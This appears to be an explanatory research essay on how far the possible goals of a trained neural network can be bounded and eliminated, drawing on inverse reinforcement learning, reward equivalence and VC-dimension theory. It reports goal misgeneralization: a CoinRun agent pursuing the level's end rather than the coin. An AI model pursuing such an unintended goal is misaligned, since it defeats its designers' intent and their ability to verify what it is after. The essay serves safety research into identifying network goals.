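# Bounding the space of possible goals a trained neural network could represent

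## Why ruling out rival goals needs a limit on how many there are

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training automatically changes those numbers, a little at a time, until the program scores well on some task. Engineers choose the task and the scoring rule but not the individual parameters, so a network can score well while pursuing a goal its designers never had in mind. Some AI safety research tries to establish which goal a given network is pursuing. One method is to list the possible goals and rule out all but one. Possible goals other than the intended one are called rival goals, and how far the method can get depends on how many of them there are.

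The video game CoinRun shows the difficulty of ruling out rival goals. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the player's character starts at the far left of a level and must get past deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent (here, a network that controls the character) on such levels, and it became good at them. Everything the agent did in training fits both "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level", because the coin was always at the end. The two goals called for different behavior only when the researchers moved the coin, and then the agent mostly ran past it to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same outcome from a replication.

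Theorists usually represent a goal by a reward function, which gives each state of the world a number that the agent tries to accumulate. The agent's policy gives its action, or its odds of each action, in every situation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as providing no training signal against an unintended goal when every policy that is optimal for that goal in the level is also optimal for the intended one. The ordinary CoinRun levels meet this definition, so more practice on them would never have corrected the agent. Both goals are training-compatible, a term that *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses for goals under which the agent's behaviour on its training data is optimal.

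### Elimination and the complete list

Elimination supports one candidate on a list by showing that the evidence rules out the others. Norton (1994), in *Science and Certainty*, describes the general form, in which some premises fix a universe of possibilities, further premises remove members of it, and the conclusion is whatever remains. In a detective story, for example, if six people were in the house and five have alibis, the sixth is guilty, provided nobody else came in.

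In CoinRun's training levels, the coin sits beside a wall, so the goal "go to the wall" also fits the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues noticed this and built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent carried on through it, which is evidence against "go to the wall" and for "move right". But the character always starts on the left, so neither experiment counts against "get as far as possible from the starting point", which also predicts that the agent will run past the coin and through the wall.

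Another kind of rival explanation keeps the intended goal but changes what the agent believes. For example, an agent might pursue coins but fail to recognise one in an unfamiliar place. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues more generally that observed behaviour only partly determines what a system will do in new surroundings, because different internal models of the world can make different actions optimal. So ruling out even one goal requires an assumption. If an agent ignores a coin, we can rule out coin-seeking only if we assume it recognised the coin.

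A gap in the list does damage in proportion to the weight of what is missing. Before any evidence comes in, each candidate has a prior, the weight it starts with. Let the favoured goal have prior s, and let all the goals missing from the list have priors that add up to u. Suppose the tests remove every listed rival, and suppose the unlisted goals predicted the results as well as the favoured goal did. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, then gives the favoured goal a probability of

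s / (s + u).

The same test results give an answer of about 98% when s = 0.50 and u = 0.01, but about 17% when s = 0.10 and u = 0.50. In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom argues that confidence in a scientific theory likewise depends on how well the evidence fits the catchall, the hypothesis that the theory is simply false. A serious new alternative can lower that confidence sharply without any new observations. Wesley Salmon, whom Rowbottom quotes, thought it hopeless to estimate how well the evidence fits the catchall, because doing so would require predicting the future history of science.

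Philosophers disagree about how much to worry about rival theories that nobody has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out Kyle Stanford's pessimistic argument that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that would later replace their own, even though the evidence they already had supported it well. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, retells John Earman's example of general relativity, which became the default theory of gravity partly because few physicists had looked for alternatives. When they did look, they found a "zoo" of them. Ruhmkorff, in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that Stanford gives no evidence that today's theories are likely to have plausible rivals that nobody has thought of. Philip Kitcher replies that critics should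 produce a rival before we discuss whether it is serious.

Rival goals for a network are easy to produce. The CoinRun program builds each level from a number, and the supply of numbers is practically unlimited. For any number k that training never used, the goal "get the coin in every level except level k, and avoid it there" exactly fits the training record of a perfect coin-collector, so there is one such rival for every unused k. Kitcher would presumably not worry about any of them, and rightly. But since they all fit the evidence, the reason for dismissing them has to be that they carry little weight, and that claim itself needs support.

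A long search that turns up no serious rivals to a theory may not be enough to support it if the space of possible rivals has no known limits. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask under what conditions failing to find rivals confirms a theory. McCoy compares such a search to an Easter egg hunt, where finding no more eggs after a thorough search is good evidence that few are left. The comparison assumes that the garden has boundaries. Similarly, McCoy notes that probability calculations succeed in searches for lost ships and aircraft because the searchers have good grounds for the limits of the search area.

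McCoy and Norton differ mainly on where to set the limit. Norton advises starting from a very large universe of possibilities, so that the premise fixing it is weak and hard to doubt. McCoy objects that size isn't all that matters, because someone who admits every logical possibility takes no risk and learns nothing from elimination beyond the evidence they already had. McCoy seems right that generality alone doesn't settle where the limit should be. But people built the trained network, unlike a law of gravity, so they can count its parameters, trace the steps of its computation and keep a record of its training data. A limit based on such facts is a premise that others can check. This is the advantage Norton claims for elimination, that it moves the risk from a rule of inference to an assumption people can investigate.

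Practical guidance in AI safety already relies on lists. *Position* (2026), which asks for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, tells researchers to list alternative explanations in advance, test them, and report which remain plausible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. It treats the top claim as unsupported until the team has dismissed every potential defeater (a reason the argument might fail) or accepted it as a residual doubt. Both procedures are sound for the possibilities people have listed, but neither can address one that nobody wrote down.

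### Three senses of "bounded"

A set of goals is bounded if it has finitely many members. An infinite set can also be bounded if its members fall into finitely many groups of near-identical goals, or if we can measure its total weight and divide it among the members. Elimination removes individual goals in the first case, whole groups in the second, and shares of the total weight in the third.

With finitely many candidates, elimination can finish, but how long it takes depends on how many candidates each test rules out. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Singling out one of N equally likely candidates takes log2 N bits, because k yes-or-no answers can form only 2^k different patterns and each candidate needs its own pattern. Suppose there are 2^50 candidates, a little over a million billion. If every test rules out exactly half of the remaining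 candidates, 50 tests leave one. If every test can remove only a single candidate, elimination may take 2^50 − 1 tests. At one test per second, halving takes less than a minute, while removing candidates one at a time could take about 36 million years.

A test can be useful even if it removes less than half of the remaining candidates. Tests that each removed a tenth of them would finish in about 330 rounds. The method becomes impractical when each test removes only one candidate, however many remain. CoinRun has tests of both kinds. Moving the coin to the middle of a level separates all the coin-seeking goals from "reach the end", "go to the wall", "move right" and "get away from the start" at once. Watching the agent play level 7,412 removes only one of the "every level except k" goals, and no single level splits that family in half. A finite count of N candidates therefore sets a minimum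 of log2 N tests, but whether anyone can get near that minimum depends on what situations they can build. Noise increases the number of tests needed, since an answer that is sometimes wrong carries less than one bit of information.

A single argument can rule out infinitely many candidates, and Norton's main example is one such argument. In 1911 and 1912, Paul Ehrenfest and Henri Poincaré studied the heat radiation of a perfectly absorbing body. Starting from very general assumptions about systems with many parts, they showed that if the radiation's total energy is finite, the allowed energies must have a gap at zero. This ruled out every theory that shared those assumptions but had continuous energies, including theories nobody had written down.

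Grouping similar goals can reduce an infinite set of possible goals to a finite number of groups. For example, infinitely many reward functions assign each of ten states a number between 0 and 1. If we divide that range into ten equal intervals and group functions by the interval each state's number falls in, there are 10^10 groups, and two functions in the same group never differ by more than 0.1 in any state. Identifying one group takes about 33 bits. Intervals one-tenth as wide give 10^20 groups and require about 66 bits, so a count of groups is meaningful only with a stated tolerance for differences within a group.

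The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates underdetermination with the fact that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Each new point rules out infinitely many curves but leaves infinitely many others. If we also know how steeply the true curve can climb, however, enough points confine the remaining curves to a narrow band, and for most purposes it no longer matters which of them is the true one. Eliminating goals in groups works the same way, ending with the conclusion that the network has some goal in the remaining group. A group can be ruled out only if the evidence counts against every goal in it.

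Grouping goals can go wrong in two ways. First, when two options are nearly tied, a tiny change in reward can reverse which one is best, so goals with almost the same rewards can recommend opposite actions. The distance between goals should therefore measure differences in behaviour. Second, some families of goals can't be covered by a finite number of small groups. The "every level except k" goals are an example if the distance between two goals is their largest disagreement in any one level, because any two of them disagree completely in some level.

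That same family can still have a finite total weight. Suppose we number the unused levels from 1 and give half the weight to the goal that makes an exception of level 1, a quarter to the one for level 2, an eighth to the one for level 3, and so on. The weights add up to 1. If an agent collects the coin in each of the first 20 levels, that rules out 20 rivals. Infinitely many remain, but together they hold only 2^-20 of the family's weight, less than one part in a million. Testing more levels can make u in the formula above as small as we like.

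Infinitely many rival goals cannot all have equal weight, because the weights would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were positive. Some rivals must therefore count for more than others, and someone has to justify the order. If most of the weight were on levels that nobody ever runs, the same 20 tests would provide almost no evidence.

Counting the groups does not give their weights either. A set can be spread throughout a space and still have zero size. The fractions between 0 and 1, for example, come arbitrarily close to every number in that range, yet their combined length is zero. Curiel (2014), in *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology*, examines how notions of closeness and size diverge in spaces with infinitely many dimensions, and warns that this makes probabilistic reasoning there hard to state precisely. So among 10^10 groups of goals,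 one might hold most of the weight, or nine billion might together hold hardly any.

### Where a limit could come from

Four things could limit the number of goals a trained network might represent. The first is its parameter count, since a fixed number of stored parameters allows only a finite number of different networks. The second is description length, the number of bits in the shortest description of a goal in a fixed language, since the number of short descriptions is limited. The third is computational depth. A forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, goes through a fixed number of layers, and this restricts what the network can compute in that run. The fourth is the training data, which are evidence against any goal that would have made the network behave differently on them.

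## Deciding what counts as one goal

The number of possible goals depends on what we count as one goal. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for reaching the coin in CoinRun and another gives 2. An agent pursuing either would play the same way, so no experiment on its behaviour could distinguish them. Reward functions that produce the same behaviour in every situation under consideration are equivalent, and it makes sense to count each class of equivalent functions as one goal.

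Counting policies would be more direct than counting goals. A policy is what the network computes, so anyone who can run the network can observe it without guessing at motives. But a policy for one set of situations is a list of responses, which doesn't show how the network would respond in other situations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour, wrote that a reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" (quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

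*Goals and short descriptions* gives the example of a maze in which every square except the exit carries the same small penalty. The program that assigns this reward is short because it only has to recognise the exit, and it works equally well in larger mazes, where a memorised list of turns would be useless. This supports treating a goal as a short program. There are only finitely many programs of any given length, and a program can still apply when the surroundings change.

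We could also count concepts. If a network has an internal representation of coins and steers towards whatever it represents as a coin, we might call that concept its goal. There would then be about as many possible goals as the network has concepts, which could be far fewer than if we counted rewards or programs.

### Every behaviour fits some reward

Reward functions are too numerous to list. Even with a single state, the reward can be any real number between 0 and 1, and Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an infinite one, contains all of those numbers.

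Having a reward function does not limit what a system might do. Any policy is optimal for the reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for doing anything else. By this standard, even a stone has the goal of falling as it does. The all-zero reward function is even less informative, because every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) point out in *Value Alignment Verification* that assuming a robot is rational therefore puts no restriction on its behaviour.

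A similar trick works for a system that chooses at random with particular odds. A common model of such a system adds a bonus for varied choices to its reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that, under this model, the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities is a reward function that produces exactly those probabilities. We could compute such a "goal" from a language model's output probabilities, but the goal would just be to write whatever the model writes.

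These trivial goals fit all the behaviour we could ever observe, so we can rule them out only on grounds other than behaviour.

### The rewards that fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for the reward behind it (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient). Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) works out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Oh goes through the short derivation in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

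Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, π(s) the policy's action there, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1. The value V(s) is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from s onwards, so

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't gain, in any state, by taking some other action b once and then returning to the policy. Either way it collects R(s) first, so R(s) cancels from the comparison, and dividing by γ leaves

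Σ [P(s′ | s, π(s)) − P(s′ | s, b)] V(s′) ≥ 0

for every state s and every other action b.

Each V(s′) is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on the policy and the environment, so each condition is a linear inequality in the rewards. A reward function on n states can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, and each inequality restricts that point to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The rewards that make the policy optimal are the points that lie in all the half-spaces. With m actions there are n(m − 1) inequalities. The all-zero reward satisfies all of them, and multiplying any solution by a positive number gives another solution.

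We can draw this set when the reward depends on just two features. Suppose an agent chooses among three paths, without discounting. The short path has no coins and no mud, the middle path has one coin and one muddy step, and the long path has two coins and four muddy steps. The reward adds c for each coin and subtracts m for each muddy step. If the agent chooses the middle path, it must be at least as good as the short one, so c − m ≥ 0. It must also be at least as good as the long one, so c − m ≥ 2c − 4m, which simplifies to c ≤ 3m. So for this agent, a coin makes up for between one and three muddy steps. The grid shows which path is best (S for short, M for middle, L for long) for various values of c and m.

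| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3 | S | S | S | S or M | M | M | M |
| m = 2 | S | S | S or M | M | M | M | M or L |
| m = 1 | S | S or M | M | M or L | L | L | L |
| m = 0 | all tie | L | L | L | L | L | L |

The cells containing M form a wedge that starts at the all-zero reward and widens without end. The wedge spans about 27 of the 360 degrees around its tip, so one choice rules out most directions but still leaves infinitely many rewards.

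Brown and colleagues draw a similar region for a small gridworld of white and grey cells, and warn about rewards on its edges. On an edge of our wedge, the middle path ties with another path, so an agent with that reward might take the middle path today and the other tomorrow without any change of goal. Because of such ties, Brown and colleagues call a robot's reward aligned with a person's only if every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward is also optimal for the person's.

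### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a way to change a reward function that never changes which policies are optimal. First attach any number Φ(s), known as a potential, to each state. Then add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In CoinRun, for example, Φ could measure how far to the right the character is, so the agent would get a bonus for advancing and lose it for retreating. The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it arrives in a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later, which is the same amount after discounting. Over a whole game, these gains and losses cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't affect. This kind of change is called potential shaping.

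*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes further changes of this sort. One is to redistribute reward across the possible next states. If a lever opens one of two doors at random, a reward of 1 behind each door has the same average as 2 behind one and 0 behind the other, so an agent that maximises its expected total reward has the same reason to pull the lever either way. Another is to change the rewards for impossible moves to any value.

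A broader kind, the optimality-preserving transformation, allows any change that keeps the same set of best actions in every state, such as penalizing a blunder by a million points instead of one. The new reward R₂ qualifies if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that the expected value of R₂ + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for every action that was best under the old reward and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Ψ is then the new value function. Potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number are all special cases.

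Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions have the same optimal policies in a given environment exactly when an optimality-preserving transformation turns one into the other. Reward functions therefore fall into separate classes, one for each possible set of optimal policies.

An environment with 4 states and 2 actions has 2^4 = 16 policies that always take the same action in the same state. In each state the best action can be the first, the second, or both in a tie, so there are at most 3^4 = 81 patterns of best actions. Grouping reward functions by these patterns reduces uncountably many functions to at most 81 classes, and picking out one of 81 equally likely classes takes about 6.3 bits. All 81 patterns occur if the reward can depend on the action, since we can give a reward of 0 for the actions in the pattern and −1 for the others. If the reward depends only on the state,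 some patterns may be impossible. For example, two actions that lead to the same state always tie.

Suppose we see which action an agent takes in each of the four states. That action must be among the best in its state, which leaves two of the three options per state, or 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 classes. Only one of these classes requires the behaviour we saw. The other 15 include a tie in at least one state, so the agent could have acted differently. If we see the agent in only two of the states, 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 classes remain.

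Grouping equivalent rewards gives a finite number of classes, at most (2^m − 1)^n for n states and m actions. This maximum grows exponentially with the number of states. With 100 states and 4 actions, it is 15^100, so specifying one class could take about 391 bits.

The number of classes is finite only if we assume that agents always choose a best action. A Boltzmann-rational agent sometimes chooses worse actions, but the worse an action is, the less likely the agent is to choose it. We can therefore tell from its behaviour whether a mistake loses one point or a million. Skalse and colleagues show that if we know how noisy such an agent is, its policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. Two goals that differ only in how many points a mistake loses now belong to different classes. In the 4-state case, the policy consists of four continuous probabilities, so there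 are uncountably many classes again. This matters in practice because many neural networks output probabilities. Dividing each probability's range into ten intervals would give 10^4 groups.

More data can't remove the remaining ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that even unlimited data from a randomising agent in one environment can't distinguish rewards related by potential shaping. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) finds that, for one standard model of a randomising agent, the reward can take any value in states the agent never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends both kinds of ambiguity to environments with continuous states and actions. For an agent that always acts optimally, Skalse and colleagues find one restriction, that the rewards in unvisited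 states can't make it worthwhile to go there. In CoinRun, the states that training never reached included levels with the coin away from the end.

### Grouping by tolerance

We can also group reward functions that are nearly equal, instead of those that produce identical behaviour. In the earlier example, ten intervals for each of ten states gave 10^10 groups. If we represent each group by the midpoints of its intervals, every reward function is within 0.05 of its group's representative in every state.

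If two rewards differ by at most ε in every state, their discounted totals under any policy differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). An agent that maximises the representative reward can therefore fall short of the best total under the true reward by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), so the shortfall is at most a fraction 2ε of that, which is 10% when ε = 0.05. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 1%, we need 100 intervals per state, which raises the number of groups to 10^20.

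Whether a 10% loss of reward is acceptable depends on the behaviour that causes it. If one of ten states is a disaster with reward 0 and the other nine have reward 1, an agent can spend one step in ten in the disaster and lose only about 10% of the total reward. The tolerance therefore has to be small enough to rule out the worst behaviour we care about, and one based on average performance may be far too loose.

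Knowing which features matter greatly reduces the number of groups. If each of the ten states is a white or grey cell, as in the gridworld of Brown and colleagues, and the reward depends only on colour, two numbers specify the reward and 100 groups are enough. They note that assuming a reward is a weighted sum of features is not restrictive in itself, because the features can be arbitrarily complicated. But the smaller count is valid only if we have the right features, and for a trained network we would have to find them.

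### When the environment changes

The 81 classes are specific to one environment, and changing the environment can split them. In the earlier example of a lever that opens one of two doors, suppose that doing nothing earns 0. One reward function gives 1 behind either door, and another gives 11 behind the left door and −9 behind the right. If the doors are equally likely to open, both rewards average 1, and an agent pursuing either will pull the lever. If the right door instead opens nine times in ten, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages −7, so an agent pursuing the second will leave the lever alone.

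Skalse and colleagues prove that knowing an agent's goal up to equivalence in one environment can give us no information about its behaviour in another. Given any reward function and two environments with different odds of moving between states, we can redistribute the reward so that its averages in the first environment stay the same, while its averages in the second take any values we like for every state and action where the odds differ. If the odds differ everywhere, each of the 81 patterns in the first environment can accompany any of the 81 patterns in the second, so all 6,561 combinations are possible.

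The paper acknowledges that this result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, we can't redistribute it this way. But classes can still split. In the example with the paths, an agent that values a coin at 1.5 muddy steps and one that values it at 1.6 make the same choice among the original three paths. If offered 20 coins for 31 muddy steps, however, the first refuses and the second accepts. Some offer will separate any two exchange rates, so there are uncountably many classes if we allow every possible environment. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to be harmless when we assume nothing further about the environment.

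The groups based on tolerance are more robust here. The limit of 2ε on the fractional loss doesn't depend on how states follow one another, so it still holds after any change in the transition probabilities. It fails when the new environment contains states that weren't in the original ten. That is a serious limitation for a network that will meet unfamiliar inputs, but it's clear when the guarantee no longer applies.

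Experiments are also useful because they can split a class of equivalent goals. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that observing a randomising agent under two different discounts, or in two sufficiently different environments, can identify its reward up to a constant. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a learner that acts for a person in a sequence of tasks and gets a demonstration each time its choice is suboptimal. Moving the coin in CoinRun also split one class of equivalent goals into several. Any count of goal classes should therefore specify the environments it covers. If it covers only the training environments, goals that would cause trouble later may be in the same class as the intended goal.

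### Requiring a goal to be simpler than the behaviour

We still have no reason to exclude the goal of doing exactly what the system does. The obvious objection is that this goal explains nothing, because it takes as long to state as the behaviour. Several researchers have based a definition on this objection.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining what a system does. A device description gives a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes the system usually takes the best action for it. Each kind starts with probability one half, which is then updated using Bayes's theorem according to how well that kind predicts the observed behaviour. In the most general version, a rule or goal that takes ℓ bits to write as a program gets weight 2^−ℓ, so longer ones count for less.

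They take three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A stone is better described as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reacts to each position without looking ahead. But describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

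Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on the path of a triangle in a grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent explanation had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device explanation could use any of about 280 trillion rules based on the triangle's last move and the cell in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. The odds favoured the agent explanation even when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, by nearly 100,000 to one.

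Some of the results depended heavily on which goals the researchers had listed. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation beat explanations with a single fixed goal, but lost badly to those that let the goal change partway. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the device explanation won. But all the listed goals concerned balloons, so the experiment didn't test "stay near the wall". This kind of test can miss a system's goal if that goal isn't on the list.

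Measuring simplicity by program length alone creates another problem. Given any goal, we can write a device program that consists of the goal plus a general procedure for finding the best action. That procedure has a fixed length, so the device program is longer than the goal by at most a constant. By this measure, behaviour that is optimal for a goal can't be much more complex than the goal. Counting computation time as well would help, because finding the best action can take far longer than checking whether the goal has been reached. But Orseau and colleagues point out that if this time counts against the device and not the agent, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by giving the goal's length double weight. This seems more ad hoc than principled, and a different weight could change what counts as an agent in close cases.

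Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes a different comparison. It takes the length of the shortest program that would achieve a candidate goal at least as well as the observed policy does, and subtracts the length of a description of the goal and the agent's starting beliefs. The policy's score is the highest result over all computable goals and a broad range of starting beliefs. If a goal and its beliefs take 100 bits to describe, and no program shorter than 700 bits does as well as the policy, the score is at least 600. For the trivial goal of copying the policy, the description is about as long as the policy's own program, so the result is about zero.

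Kosoy avoids the short all-purpose planning procedure by using beliefs that assign some probability to every computable environment. No program can find the exactly optimal policy for such beliefs, so nobody can calculate the score for a real network either. Kosoy acknowledges that a more practical definition will need to replace this one.

Proposals like these exclude the trivial goals, but not every goal we would like to exclude. One that remains is "get the coin in every level except level 7,412". The exception adds about 13 bits for the number and a few more for the word "except", so the goal is still very short compared with a complicated coin-collecting policy. The simplicity requirement therefore doesn't exclude goals of this kind, although it gives us a reason to assign them less weight.

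The requirement can also favour the wrong goal when the agent is incompetent. *Goal-directedness* describes a wasp that gets caught in a sugar-water trap. The wasp was presumably looking for sugar, but the goal of ending up in the trap predicts its behaviour better and ranks higher under reasonable measures of accuracy and complexity. A network that pursues the intended goal badly could be assigned the wrong goal in the same way.

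Mistakes like the wasp's are a reason to infer an agent's goal and its shortcomings together. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied this approach in 2018 and proved that preferring the simplest joint explanation always allows degenerate solutions, as Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, an agent that tries to win and succeeds behaves just like one that tries to lose and always picks the worst move for that purpose. The second explanation is only a few bits longer, because it just reverses both the goal and the competence.

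*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) separates the question of which goal a system is optimising from how far it is optimising any goal. The simplicity requirement helps more with the second question. On the first, Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two different goals, those goals must agree in a certain approximate sense. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Kosoy also thinks there is no canonical way to assign a goal to a rock, so a unique goal was only plausible for strongly goal-directed systems.

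All of this depends on the language we write the goals in. "Coin" is one short word in English but would take a long program to define in terms of pixels. The most relevant language for a trained network might be its own concepts. If it has 1,000 concepts, there are 1,000 goals of the form "pursue A", which take about 10 bits each to specify, and a million of the form "pursue A unless B", which take about 20. The goal with the exception for level 7,412 would be among these only if the network had a concept for that level, which seems unlikely if it never trained there.

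To use such a list, we would have to find the network's concepts and show that one of them directs its behaviour. These concepts might not match ours. If a CoinRun agent had a single concept covering both coins and end walls, "get the coin" would not be on the list.

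## The limit from parameter count

A computer stores a trained network as a finite list of numbers, so a given architecture (the network's layout of units and connections) allows only finitely many networks. If the network has P parameters of b bits each, the list takes up bP bits, and there are 2^(bP) possible lists. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 2 gigabytes, and the number of possible lists is 2^(1.6 × 10^10), which has about 4.8 billion digits.

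The number of possible parameter settings also limits how many goals the network can represent, provided some rule assigns each setting at most one goal. That goal could be a class of equivalent rewards, a short program or a concept. Different goals require different settings, so there can't be more goals than settings.

This argument assumes nothing about training, which makes it hard to dispute. But the limit is far too high to help much in eliminating possible goals. Even if every yes-or-no test halved the list of possible goals, we would need 16 billion tests, which would take about 500 years at one per second.

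We can lower the limit by counting functions instead of lists of parameters, because many lists produce the same function. Consider a network with a single unit and two inputs, each 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by a parameter, adds a third parameter, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Three 16-bit parameters allow 2^48 lists. But the two inputs have only four combinations, so there are only 16 possible functions. The unit can produce 14 of them, all except the one that outputs 1 exactly when the inputs differ and the one that outputs 1 exactly when they match. Specifying one of 14 functions takes less than 4 bits, compared with 48 for the parameters.

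*The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (2019) studies this smaller exponent, the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions an architecture can compute. Finding it can be hard even for simple architectures. For large networks, we can start by subtracting the duplicates we know about.

### Different parameters, same function

Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function, because the next layer receives the same signals. A layer of 4,096 units has 4,096 × 4,095 × … × 1 possible orders, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 43,000. Treating all the orders as one network therefore reduces the exponent by at most about 43,000 bits. A network with 60 such layers, each fully connected to the next, has about a billion parameters. For the whole network, the reduction is at most about 2.6 million bits, or 0.016% of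 the 16 billion.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count 10^55,109 possible orders of the units in ResNet50, a well-known image classifier, compared with about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Specifying one of these orders takes only about 183,000 bits, whereas ResNet50's roughly 25 million parameters take up 400 million bits at 16 bits each.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys other parameter changes that leave the network's function unchanged. Many networks use ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we double all the weights coming into such a unit and halve all the weights going out, the two changes cancel.

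A larger saving comes from attention heads, the parts of a transformer (the design behind most language models) that bring in information from elsewhere in the text. Each head has four parameter matrices that work in pairs, and only the product of each pair affects the output. We can therefore multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and its partner by the inverse without changing the output. For a head of size 128 in a model of width 2,048, this makes about 33,000 of the head's million or so parameters (3%) redundant. We can also reorder the heads in a layer, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) describes, but this saves only 44 bits for 16 heads.

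The 3% figure treats parameters as exact real numbers. With 16-bit parameters, most of these changes preserve the function only approximately because of rounding errors. Even if we apply the full reduction to every parameter in the network, the exponent is still above 15 billion.

Some duplicates exist only for particular parameter values. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives two examples, dead units, which never affect the output, and identical units, whose outgoing weights can change as long as their sum stays the same. If a dead unit has 4,096 outgoing weights, we can set them to any values, which gives 2^65,536 networks with the same function. We can't subtract those bits from the exponent, because most networks may have no dead units. But these duplicates show that some functions take up far more of the parameter space than others, which matters if we weigh goals instead of counting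 them.

### Counting answers to a set of questions

We could also count behaviours as different only if they differ on a particular set of inputs, such as test questions. Suppose the network answers yes or no to each of m inputs, so there are 2^m possible patterns of answers. The growth function, Π(m), is the largest number of patterns that the architecture can produce on any set of m inputs as its parameters vary. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest m for which Π(m) = 2^m.

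Suppose the single unit takes the two coordinates of a point in a plane as its inputs, and its parameters can be any real numbers. The unit then divides the plane with a straight line and outputs yes on one side and no on the other. On m points (for m of at least 2), it can produce at most m² − m + 2 patterns of yes and no.

| Number of points | Patterns the unit can produce | All conceivable patterns |
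|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 92 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 9,902 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

The VC dimension is 3, so each of the first three questions doubles the number of possible answer patterns. After that, the number grows much more slowly. Although real-valued parameters allow infinitely many networks, those networks can answer 100 questions in fewer than 10,000 ways.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove a similar result for deep networks of ReLU units. If there are W parameters and L layers, the VC dimension is at most a constant times

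W L log W,

and some networks reach a constant times W L log(W/L). For m of at least L̄W, the growth function is at most

(4emL)^(L̄W),

where e is about 2.718 and L̄ is an average depth between 1 and L, which is higher when more of the parameters are near the input.

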